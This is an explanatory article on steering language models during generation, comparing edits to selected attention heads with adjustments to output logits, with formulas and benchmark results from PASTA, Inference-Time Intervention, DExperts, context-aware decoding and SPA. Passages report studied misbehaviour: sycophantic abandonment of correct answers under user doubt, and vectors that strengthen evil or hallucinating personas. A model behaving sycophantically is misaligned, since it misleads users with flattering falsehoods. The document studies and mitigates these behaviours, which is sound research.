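# Steering a language model by editing attention heads or by adjusting output logits

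## Two places to intervene while a model generates text

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Software generates longer answers by repeatedly running the model, picking a next piece and appending it to the text. Developers who want different behaviour usually reword the prompt or train the network further. Decoding-time steering instead changes the computation while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

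A typical use of steering is to make a model give more weight to part of a prompt, such as a short instruction accompanying a long document. Researchers have tried to do this inside the model by editing attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier words to later ones, and at the end by adjusting the output logits, the scores the model gives to every possible next word. Some researchers consider edits to heads brittle and hard to transfer to a new model. Others find that these edits work better than adjusting logits if the heads and the strength of the edit are chosen well.

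### From the prompt to the next token

Most current language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. Consider a prompt that gives an old fact and then a new one: "Previously, Kevin Garnett is a professional basketball player. Currently ...". The next token should be "baseball", but Garnett was a basketball player, so the training data make "basketball" more likely.

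A lookup table first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of a hidden state, called the residual stream, which the model keeps for each position in the text. The hidden state then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to it twice, once from a block of attention heads and once from a feed-forward network. The hidden state at any depth is therefore the sum of the original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) makes this point and describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it.

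The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) follows the design of Meta's LLaMA family and has 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. If its heads have 128 numbers each, a common size, it has 32 heads per layer and 1,024 in total.

The feed-forward network treats every position separately. Only the heads move information between positions, so in the Garnett prompt it falls to them to bring "baseball" from the second sentence to the end of the third. Each head multiplies the hidden state at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The query at the current position $i$, compared with the key at an earlier position $j$, gives an attention score. A function named softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the head adds up the values in those proportions:

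$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

$q$, $k$ and $v$ are the query, key and value vectors, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. $W_O$ is another learned matrix, which converts the result back to the size of the hidden state, and $h_i$ is the vector the head adds to that state. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The sum stops at $j = i$ because a model that generates text from left to right must not use later positions. In practice, the software sets the scores of those positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

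Softmax takes any list of numbers $z$ and returns positive shares that sum to one:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

The output probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding $c$ to a single logit multiplies its term in the softmax fraction by $e^c$.

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *GQA* to speed up generation, and *HydraHead* (2026) describes it as the predominant arrangement in modern large models. Each query head still has its own attention weights, so a steering edit to those weights can target one head, but an edit to a shared key or value affects every head in the group.

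After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the hidden state at the final position into a score, or output logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Suppose "basketball" has a logit of 5, "baseball" has a logit of 4, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The probabilities are then about 73% and 27%, so greedy decoding gives the outdated answer, "basketball".

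### Three points of intervention

An edit to an attention head can change the weights $a_{ij}$ in the formula, which determine the positions the head draws on, or the values and $W_O$, which determine what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues treat the separation between these two roles as the main thing to understand about heads. The output logits are a third place to intervene.

Attention reweighting changes the weights $a_{ij}$. The best-known example is PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering), which Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) presented in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*. It shifts attention towards a marked part of the prompt in a selected set of heads. Suppose a head at the end of the Garnett prompt gives 60% of its attention to the old fact, 20% to the new one and 20% to everything else. Tripling the new fact's share and rescaling so that the total is again one yields about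 43%, 43% and 14%. Because the shares must sum to one, the remaining text loses weight even though only the new fact's share was raised. Emphasizing an instruction can therefore leave too little attention for other material the model needs.

The same edit can be made one step earlier, to the scores. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) uses the property of softmax given above to write several steering methods in a common form, as constants added to some of the scores before the softmax. Tripling a share before rescaling is the same as adding the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, to the corresponding scores.

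Reweighting requires software that can read and overwrite the attention of particular heads during a run. Zhang and colleagues stress that PASTA doesn't need model weights, gradients or intermediate results from the feed-forward networks. But flash attention, a widely used technique for saving memory, never stores the full table of attention scores, as Ainslie and colleagues mention. Software built around it has to provide another way to edit attention or use a slower routine.

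Head-output steering adds a vector to the sum inside the brackets, before the multiplication by $W_O$, and leaves the attention weights unchanged. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, did this to make LLaMA models answer more truthfully. They found the heads whose outputs best distinguished true from false answers, computed a direction that separated the two, and shifted those heads' outputs along it at every generated token. The method requires access to the model's internal activations and labelled examples from which to compute the vector, but no marked passage in the prompt.

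Logit adjustment happens after all the layers have finished. In the Garnett example, adding 2 to the logit of "baseball" would reverse the two probabilities. A useful method must work out which tokens to raise without knowing the answer. *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (Tian and Zhang, 2025) describes a method, SPA, that does this by comparing the logits from the full prompt with those from a copy in which the marked part is masked. The software needs access to the logits of the whole vocabulary, or at least of the leading candidates, and must change them before the decoding rule applies. SPA also replaces the input vectors of the masked tokens, so it needs access to the model's input and output but not to the layers between them. Tian and Zhang built it on the generation interface of Hugging Face's Transformers, a common open-source library, which provides access to both.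 A commercial service that returns only finished text allows none of the three kinds of edit.

### How far an edit travels

The points of intervention differ most in what happens next. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give a small example with two layers, each reduced to one head that only copies and transforms. Writing $x$ for the input vector, $W^1$ and $W^2$ for the operations of the two heads, and $W_U$ for the unembedding, the output logits are

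$$xW_U + xW^1W_U + xW^2W_U + xW^1W^2W_U$$

The first head appears in two terms, one where its contribution is added directly to the logits and one where the second head transforms that contribution again. Editing the first head therefore changes the logits directly and also changes the second head's input.

A real model has many more such paths, and they are more complicated. The altered hidden state also feeds the queries and keys of later heads, so their attention weights shift too. The feed-forward networks respond to it nonlinearly, so doubling an edit may not double its effect. An edit in layer 10 of a 32-layer model passes through 22 more layers before it reaches the logits. Elhage and colleagues note that information in the hidden state persists unless a later layer actively removes it, and they saw hints that some heads and neurons do remove it. It is therefore hard to work out the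 final effect of a head edit without running the model.

The edit also affects later tokens. They attend to keys and values computed from the hidden states at earlier positions, and changing those hidden states changes the keys and values in every layer above the edit.

Adjusting the output logits affects only the choice of token within the current step, because the hidden states, keys and values are already final. Under greedy decoding, an adjustment that leaves the top-ranked token in place has no effect. If the adjustment changes the token, the new token becomes part of the input and every layer processes it from the next step on, so one different word can redirect an entire answer. Tian and Zhang discuss a harmful case of this in computer code, where an irrelevant variable early on can influence later lines.

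Logit adjustment is therefore not a purely local operation. In SPA, at least, it also draws on the model's internal computation, because the masked copy of the prompt runs through all the layers and the difference between the two sets of logits reflects the marked text's cumulative effect across them. Logit adjustment does avoid giving a layer an internal state that the unedited model would not have produced.

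### Two meanings of "logits"

The word "logits" can be ambiguous in this field. In machine learning, it refers to numbers on their way into a softmax, and a transformer has a softmax in every attention head as well as one at the output. Guardieiro and colleagues write "attention logits" for the scores inside a head, and *Machine Learning* (2025) uses plain "logits" for the products of queries and keys. "Adding a bias to the logits" could therefore mean an edit in layer 3 or one after the last layer. The use of "attention scores" also varies, since Zhang and colleagues use it for the numbers after the softmax, which others call attention weights. From here on, "logits" alone means the output scores over the vocabulary, "attention scores" means the numbers in a head before its softmax, and "attention weights" means the shares after it.

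### The tests that recur

Four of the tests come from the experiments on PASTA. In CounterFact, the source of the Garnett example, the prompt states an old fact and a new one. The score is how often the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, for both the original question and reworded versions. Bias in Bios, originally made for research on gender bias, is a collection of short professional biographies. The first sentence of each names the person's occupation, the rest may distract from it, and the model has to rank the right occupation first among 28.

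Zhang and colleagues made the other two from the same biographies. In pronoun changing, the model must replace "she" and "he" with "they" and state the person's occupation. A stricter count also requires it to change forms such as "her" and "his". In JSON formatting, the model must give the occupation in JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read. One score measures whether the JSON is valid, and another whether the occupation in it is correct. The second score matters because a heavily steered model can produce valid JSON with the wrong content.

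The experiments on SPA mainly test programming. HumanEval is a set of 164 Python tasks from OpenAI. MBPP has 974 simpler tasks written by crowd workers, and Tian and Zhang used a cleaned-up subset of 427. The usual measure for both is Pass@1, the percentage of tasks for which the model's single attempt passes every test case. IFEval tests general instruction following. Its prompts contain requirements that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas, and the score is the share of these requirements that the answers meet.

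### The objection to editing attention

Tian and Zhang considered editing attention directly but decided against it, because it requires finding which heads in which layers to steer and because a direct edit "does not synchronize with other components like the feedforward layers". They consider the approach "fairly brittle and costly" and present logit adjustment as a fast and reliable substitute that does not depend on the particular model.

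The feed-forward networks do receive the result of an edited head, since both work on the same hidden state. The synchronisation problem is more plausibly that training fitted these networks to the outputs of unedited heads, and that they may respond badly to anything else. The damage would then depend on the head and on the size of the edit. Tian and Zhang do not test this mechanism separately. To explain why PASTA did worse than SPA on code, they suggest that internal edits are sensitive and can have unexpected effects, and that the choice of heads may not generalise from one task to another, but they label both explanations hypothetical. Zhang and colleagues had already reported, contrary to the second explanation, that heads selected on some tasks also improved results on tasks not used in the selection.

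## The case for editing selected attention heads

Each attention head has its own learned matrices, so training can give different heads different functions. If only a few heads handle a behaviour, editing only those heads should change that behaviour and leave the model's other abilities largely intact. Editing the whole hidden state, which mixes the contributions of all the heads, would probably affect those other abilities more.

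There is direct evidence that attention heads specialise. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) studied this specialisation in models that handle text and images in *Head pursuit*. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "The portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds", preceded by a question about either the manager or a climate model. They then compared the key vectors for the word "capital" after the relevant and irrelevant questions. The vectors differed considerably in some heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, but hardly at all in the early layers.

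### How PASTA shifts attention

PASTA uses this specialisation to convey emphasis. The user marks part of the prompt, for example with asterisks, and the software records which tokens are marked. The marked part need not be continuous. Zhang and colleagues marked the new fact in CounterFact, the first sentence of the biography in Bias in Bios, and the closing instruction in the pronoun and JSON tasks. A profiling run, done once per model, identifies the heads to edit.

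During generation each listed head computes its attention weights as usual. The software then multiplies the weights of all unmarked tokens by a scaling factor α, which lies between 0 and 1, and divides every weight by the new total:

$$a'_{ij} = \begin{cases} a_{ij}/C_i & \text{if token } j \text{ is marked} \\ \alpha\, a_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad C_i = \sum_{j\ \text{marked}} a_{ij} + \alpha \sum_{j\ \text{unmarked}} a_{ij}$$

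If the marked tokens together held a share $m$ of the head's attention before the edit, they hold $m/(m + \alpha(1-m))$ after it. Zhang and colleagues fixed α at 0.01. With that value, a marked span's share rises from 10% to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.009), or about 92%, and the share held by the rest of the prompt drops from 90% to about 8%.

The edit multiplies the odds in favour of the marked text by 100, so the result depends heavily on the share of the head's attention that text had before. A span with 1% of the attention rises to about 50%, but one with 0.1% rises only to 9%.

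Scaling the marked tokens up by 1/α would give the same result after the division, but Zhang and colleagues consider scaling down more numerically stable. They decided against adding a constant to the marked tokens' weights because addition blurs the differences among those tokens. Suppose two marked tokens have weights of 9% and 1%. Multiplication keeps their ratio at nine to one, but adding 1 to both weights and rescaling gives about 36% and 34%, so the important word gets barely more weight than the unimportant one. This objection applies only to adding after the softmax, since adding to the scores before it amounts to multiplying the weights.

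### PASTA's results in 2023

Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on two early open models, LLaMA-7B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Each task had 1,000 examples for profiling, 1,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. They compared PASTA with the plain prompt, with the same prompt plus asterisks or quotation marks around the important part, and with few-shot prompting, which put three worked examples at the start. They ran one version of PASTA that included the task under test in profiling, and another that profiled only on the other three tasks, which is closer to the situation of a user who has a new task and no labelled examples.

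The main results for LLaMA-7B, in per cent, were as follows.

| Method | Valid JSON | Right occupation in JSON | Pronouns changed | Bias in Bios | CounterFact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60.0 | 54.9 | 71.8 | 87.4 | 58.5 | 67.3 |
| Few-shot prompting | 84.9 | 73.6 | 59.1 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 73.5 |
| PASTA, test task left out of profiling | 88.2 | 49.1 | 83.7 | 93.5 | 98.8 | 85.9 |
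| PASTA, test task included | 96.6 | 85.1 | 96.4 | 95.3 | 99.6 | 95.5 |

The average weights the four tasks equally and includes the stricter pronoun measure and the reworded CounterFact questions. On GPT-J, it was 59.7 for few-shot prompting, 77.8 for PASTA with the test task left out, and 85.2 for PASTA with it included. Asterisks were not an effective substitute for PASTA, as they lowered LLaMA-7B's average to 49.4.

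The clearest support for editing selected attention heads comes from CounterFact. On the reworded questions, LLaMA-7B scored 49.8% with few-shot prompting, slightly below its score with the plain prompt. With PASTA it scored 99%, even when CounterFact was excluded from the profiling.

The edit worked less well for JSON formatting. When profiling left that task out, LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON more often than with the plain prompt but gave the correct occupation less often. GPT-J did even worse when profiling included the task. It produced valid JSON 91.5% of the time but gave the correct occupation only 18.6% of the time, compared with 25.1% with the plain prompt. This is oversteering, because the edit enforced the formatting instruction but made the model neglect the biography.

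Better wording also produced some of the gain. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions of the instructions for the JSON and pronoun tasks. Without steering, the average score over both models was 47.9 with the original wording and 67.1 with a rephrased version. PASTA still added about 20 points to the rephrased version, and it helped more with the original and a shortened version. Few-shot prompting depended heavily on the choice of examples, with five sets giving LLaMA-7B scores from 43.9% to 84.9% on the pronoun task. The best set slightly beat PASTA with that task left out.

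### The flaw in the pronoun score

The pronoun results need a further correction. The original score counted an empty answer as perfect because an empty answer has no pronouns left to replace. Li, Niu and colleagues credit the public peer review of the PASTA paper with finding this flaw. Their new score multiplies the share of pronouns converted by the share of the original text's other words that appear in the answer. A model that converts every pronoun but drops half the other words now scores 50%, and an empty answer scores zero.

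Zhang and colleagues did not report how many answers were empty, but they measured fluency, a score that falls when text becomes repetitive, and discarded results below 3.0. On LLaMA-7B, when profiling included the pronoun task, fluency on that task fell from 6.10 with the plain prompt to 5.43 with PASTA. The sample answers they printed are complete rewritten biographies, some with repetitive remarks at the end. Empty answers are therefore unlikely to account for most of the gain. The result for GPT-J is more doubtful, because when profiling left out the pronoun task, its score of 91.6% came with a fluency of exactly 3.00, down from 5.91.

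PASTA still beats few-shot prompting when the pronoun task is excluded from the averages. LLaMA-7B then averages 78.9 with few-shot prompting, 87.0 with PASTA when the test task is left out of profiling, and 95.2 when it is included. For GPT-J, the averages are 68.2, 73.7 and 82.9. Excluding the pronoun task shrinks PASTA's lead, most of all when the test task is left out of profiling. The flaw may also have affected which heads PASTA edited, since profiling ranked them by their performance on these same tasks.

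Two of the four tasks have become easy for modern models. Li, Niu and colleagues omitted JSON formatting because these models are nearly perfect at it, and four of the five Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested scored above 93 on the corrected pronoun measure without steering. CounterFact is still hard for the models they tested, which chose the new fact only 38% to 55% of the time without steering.

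### Adding a vector to what heads write

Reweighting can only make a head draw more on text already in the context. Steering a head's output doesn't require such text, so it suits aims like truthfulness. The standard method comes from *Inference-Time Intervention*. Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. They turned its reference answers into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs labelled true or false and ran these through LLaMA-7B.

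For each head, they recorded the output at the last token and trained a probe, here a simple linear classifier, to predict the label from it. Many heads did no better than chance. The best, in layer 14, reached 83.3% on pairs held back from training. For each of the heads with the most accurate probes, the steering direction $\theta$ runs from the head's average output on false pairs to its average output on true ones. A selected head then writes

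$$h_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j + s\,\sigma\,\theta\Big) W_O$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along $\theta$, and $s$ is the strength of the edit. (Li and colleagues write α for the strength, but it has nothing to do with PASTA's α.) Their preferred setting for LLaMA-7B was 48 of its 1,024 heads with a strength of 15. A shift of fifteen standard deviations is far outside a head's normal range, so the worry that later layers will receive unfamiliar inputs is a reasonable one here.

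A model can score perfectly on truthfulness by always replying "I have no comment", so the main measure multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. For Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, the edit raised this measure from 32.5% to 65.1% and from 51.5% to 74.0%, respectively. On LLaMA-7B itself, when each method could use 5% of the questions, the edit raised it from 30.5% to 43.5%. Few-shot prompting did better, at 49.5%, and combining it with the edit reached 51.4%.

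The choice of heads and the choice of direction both affected the results. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, editing selected heads gave 42.3% and editing all heads gave 35.4%, each at its own best strength. A random direction gave 31.2%, barely more than the unedited model.

The edit's effect on other abilities is less clear. With the same heads, directions and settings, LLaMA-7B improved slightly on three other sets of questions. On one of these, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects called MMLU, its score rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. But the edited models became worse at predicting ordinary web text. Vicuna's average loss rose from 2.63 to 3.36, so it typically gave the actual next token about half as much probability as before.

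Later methods keep the same basic approach but try to narrow the edit. *IDEEA* (2026) also ranks heads by probe accuracy and edits only the top-ranked ones. It explains that where a probe performs at chance, the computed direction is mostly noise, and adding it harms the model without changing the target behaviour. *LocUS* (2026) uses the scoring procedure of Basile and colleagues to select heads whose contributions can be rebuilt from a few directions tied to relevant words. It then edits only part of each selected head's output.

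Heads specialised for one task can also matter for others. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports that editing 1, 7 and 12 heads in three vision-language models improved how well they judged directional relations. Editing equal numbers of random heads did not reproduce the gains. However, the selected heads also affected answers to general questions about images more than random heads did. Selecting heads does not always help. In *ChainSearch* (2026), a study of reasoning on a synthetic task, selected heads had no consistent advantage over random ones.

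### Three heads and a persona

Two studies from 2026 compare places to intervene inside a model. Neither tests adjusting output logits, so they support editing attention heads only in comparison with other internal edits.

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) started from a known weakness of adding vectors to the hidden state. A large enough vector produces the desired persona, but the text soon becomes incoherent. They observed this while MMLU scores barely changed, so testing only factual knowledge would have missed it. Their explanation is that the hidden state also carries much information unrelated to the persona, and a vector computed there amplifies some of it.

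The experiments covered six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each persona had five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair calling for the trait and the other for neutral behaviour. The model answered 20 questions under each prompt. The average difference between the two sets of hidden states gave a persona direction at every layer. In Qwen, this direction changed gradually, turned sharply after the attention block of layer 20, and then stayed nearly constant. In Llama, the sharp turn came at layer 14.

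To find the heads responsible, Izawa and colleagues split the attention block's persona vector into each head's contribution and took the dot product of each contribution with the whole vector. The same three heads in layer 20 of Qwen stood out for every persona, as did three heads in layer 14 of Llama. The researchers named these "style modulation heads".

To check the role of high-scoring heads in Qwen, Izawa and colleagues prompted the model to adopt the persona and set the outputs of these heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then also in layers 15 and 19. The persona weakened sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Removing random heads had no such effect. Because the test also included heads in two more layers, it is better evidence for a small group of persona heads than for exactly three.

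The main experiment compared edits to the three heads with edits to the whole attention output and to the hidden state at two points in the layer. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Each method's summary score was the highest average trait score it could reach with coherence of at least 80. In making Qwen humorous, editing the three heads scored 60.7, compared with 28.9 for the attention output and 29.6 for the better hidden-state edit. The experiment both strengthened and suppressed each of six personas, and editing the three heads did best in 11 of the 12 cases on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

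All three exceptions on Llama involved strengthening a harmful trait. For hallucination, editing the hidden state just after the attention block scored 56.3, while editing the heads scored 38.5. Hidden-state edits also sometimes did less damage to MMLU scores and instruction following when strengthening harmful traits. Izawa and colleagues infer that harmful behaviour draws on more of the model than style does. They also found style modulation heads in two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, but these were spread over several layers.

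Li and colleagues point out that adding fixed vectors to head outputs is the same as adding one fixed vector per layer to the hidden state, so the advantage of editing heads cannot come simply from leaving the hidden state alone. The vector itself is different, because one built from three heads contains only what those heads write and so leaves out much of the other incidental difference between the persona answers and the neutral ones.

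### Heads that attend to a user's doubt

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studies one form of sycophancy, in which a model answers a TruthfulQA question correctly, the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that the model abandons in this way.

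They trained probes on the hidden state, the feed-forward outputs and each attention head of Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. In Gemma-3, a probe on the hidden state at layer 15 distinguished sycophantic from steadfast answers with 99.6% accuracy. Only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, gave a strong signal. The sycophancy rates, in per cent, show that the hidden state was the best place to detect sycophancy but not the best place to change it.

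| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction in heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction in heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction in feed-forward output | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction in hidden state | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The evidence is much stronger for Llama than for Gemma. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that was the test set, the head edit reduced Gemma's reversals from 35 of 86 correct first answers to 31 of 90, which could easily be chance. It reduced Llama's from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is very unlikely to be chance. Even on Llama, a random direction achieved about a third of the reduction, so part of the effect may come from disturbing these heads in any direction.

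The system prompt was also competitive with the head edit on accuracy. On Llama, 48.2% of answers after the challenge were correct with the prompt and 49.3% with the head edit, compared with 37.2% with neither. On Gemma, 53.6% were correct after the challenge with the edit and 48.1% with the prompt, but more first answers were correct with the prompt.

Genadi and colleagues then compared the 32 Gemma heads whose probes were most accurate with the 32 whose probes were least accurate. While the model wrote its second answer, the heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, while the others spread their attention over the whole conversation. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works by reducing attention to the objection. But adding a vector to a head's output does not change that head's attention weights at the same step. The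 vector could counteract the information the head has copied from the objection, or change what later heads attend to, and the experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

Genadi and colleagues also tested whether resisting pressure is just a by-product of being truthful, and found that they could steer the two behaviours largely independently. Steering Gemma along the truthful direction from *Inference-Time Intervention* made both its first and second answers more accurate but left the sycophancy rate almost unchanged. Steering along the sycophancy direction lowered that rate with little effect on accuracy. The two behaviours shared about a third of their 32 best heads, but within heads the two directions were weakly opposed on average.

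## The case for adjusting output logits

Any steering method affects a model's answer only by changing which tokens the model picks, and the output logits determine that choice. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park et al., 2026) gives this as a reason to intervene at the logits directly. Logits also have the same form in every language model, so adding to them works the same way regardless of how many attention heads a model has or what those heads do. It also leaves the model's layers unchanged.

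At a single step, a method that adjusts only the logits can achieve as much as one that acts earlier in the model. Xia, Tang and Deng (2026) point out in *EMO* that any change to a model's weights or prompt has the same effect on the next token as adding a certain vector to the logits, namely the new logits minus the old ones. The same is true of an edit to attention heads, so the right logit adjustment could reproduce the edit's effect on any given token. The difficulty is finding the vector without making the edit. Researchers have obtained it from a second model, from a second run of the same model, and from word counts.

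### Corrections from a second model

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, used a small model to guide a larger one. They trained the small model on labelled text, such as positive and negative film reviews, with a code at the start of each text giving its label. During generation, the software runs the small model once with the desired code and once with the opposite one. For every candidate token, it compares how probable the text including that token is under the two codes. Bayes' rule turns the comparison into $P(c \mid x_{1:t})$, the probability that the text up to and including the token belongs to the desired class $c$. The large model's probability for the token changes accordingly:

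$$P'(x_t) \propto P(x_t)\, P(c \mid x_{1:t})^{s}$$

where $s$ is the strength. This is the same as adding $s \log P(c \mid x_{1:t})$ to the token's logit.

Comparing two codes removes what they have in common. A model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under either code, so the comparison does little to raise the word's probability. The large model can therefore write positively about other subjects without drifting into film reviews. The two models must split text into tokens in the same way.

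Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replaced the classifier with a subtraction. They trained one model on text with the desired property (the expert) and another on text with the opposite property (the anti-expert). If $z$ stands for the logits of the model to be steered, and $z^+$ and $z^-$ for those of the expert and anti-expert, the new logits are

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)$$

This α sets the strength of the adjustment and is unrelated to PASTA's α. The software first discards tokens that have a low probability under the steered model itself, so that they can't appear in the output.

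The main test was to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. The model continued 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times each, and an automatic classifier checked whether any of the 25 continuations was toxic. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 52.0 | 25.5 |
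| PPLM | 51.8 | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1 | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8 | 32.4 |

PPLM is an earlier method that repeatedly adjusts the model's hidden states during generation, guided by a classifier. PPLM was so slow that Liu and colleagues ran it on only 1,000 of the prompts. Adjusting logits did better than PPLM in this comparison, but PPLM does not select attention heads, so the result provides little evidence about methods that do.

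The most persuasive result for portability came from GPT-3 Ada. Liu and colleagues could use the model only through OpenAI's API, which returned the log probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens at each step and nothing else about the model's computation. They adjusted those values with an expert and anti-expert built on GPT-2, which reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

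Both methods need extra models for each new property, though training them can take little data and compute. Training an expert and an anti-expert on about 650 comments each took about three minutes on one graphics processor, and the pair reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi. But no such training set exists for the instruction a user happens to mark in a prompt.

### One model, with and without the context

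The version of DExperts with only an anti-expert uses the steered model as its own expert, which gives $(1+\alpha)z - \alpha z^-$. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula without a second model. In its method, context-aware decoding, $z^-$ comes from the same model given the question without the accompanying document.

They illustrate it with a document stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina had won, LLaMA still answered "Two", which had been true when its training data were written. Without the document, the model prefers "Two" even more strongly. Subtracting part of those logits therefore lowers "Two" relative to "Three". In terms of probabilities, the method multiplies each token's probability by

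$$\left(\frac{p(\text{token with the document})}{p(\text{token without it})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

and rescales the results to sum to one. A token gains if the document makes it more likely. If the document makes no difference to any token, the correction has no effect at any strength.

Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on eight models from four families: OPT, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and FLAN-T5. In one test, NQ-Swap, a random name replaces the correct answer in each document, and the model should answer with the name in the document. Context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's score on this test from 9.6% to 37.7%. With the original documents, its score rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. All eight models improved on NQ-Swap at the same adjustment strength. In the question-answering tests, scores fell only for the two FLAN-T5 models on the original documents, by 1.5 and 3.0 points. Shi and colleagues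 suggest that this was because FLAN-T5 had already been trained on that dataset.

Later evidence points to a more general drawback. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) ran context-aware decoding on six newer models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families. It raised scores by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted what the models had learned but lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages, and by 6.2 points on ordinary passages for Llama-3.1-8B. One question was what year the US hockey team won the Olympics, and the passage gave 1960. The unsteered model answered correctly, but with context-aware decoding it replied "not provided". The method favors tokens that would be unlikely without the passage, so it doesn't favor an answer the model already knows.

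Lee and colleagues reduced this damage by using two comparisons instead of one. Removing the passage also changes the instruction that refers to it, so a single comparison mixes two effects. They compared the full prompt with one copy that contained an unrelated passage and another that told the model to ignore the passage, and gave each comparison its own strength. This added 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. The result therefore depends on both what the second run leaves out and how strongly the software amplifies the difference.

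### How SPA calculates its correction

Tian and Zhang designed SPA for a related problem in programming. In five code models, they found that the share of attention on the user's prompt fell as the generated program grew. They call this attention dilution, though part of the fall occurs simply because each new token takes a share of the attention. They also found that incorrect programs were longer on average than correct ones at every level of difficulty, and almost twice as long for hard tasks. This fits their explanation that dilution leads to errors, but a model that has misunderstood a task may also write more code.

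At each step, SPA compares the logits from the original prompt, $z$, with the logits from the masked copy, $z^{\text{mask}}$. To make the copy, SPA replaces the input vector of each marked token with that of a special token that has almost no meaning, such as DeepSeek-Coder's padding token. Replacing the marked tokens instead of deleting them keeps the rest of the text in the same positions.

To combine the two, Tian and Zhang define $F(\omega)$ as the logits the model would produce if the marked text had ω times its normal influence. The masked run gives $F(0)$ and the original run gives $F(1)$. The aim is to find $F(\omega)$ for some ω above 1. They start with a Taylor expansion, which builds a function from its value and derivatives at one point:

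$$F(\omega) = F(0) + \omega F'(0) + \frac{\omega^2}{2} F''(0) + \dots$$

They drop everything after the second term. They then estimate the slope $F'(0)$ from the two runs, as $F(1) - F(0)$ divided by $1 - 0$. Substituting this gives

$$F(\omega) \approx F(0) + \omega\,\big(F(1) - F(0)\big) = \omega z + (1-\omega)\, z^{\text{mask}}$$

This is a straight line through the two known points, extended beyond the second. Rearranging it shows how SPA changes the original logits:

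$$\omega z + (1-\omega) z^{\text{mask}} = z + (\omega - 1)\,(z - z^{\text{mask}})$$

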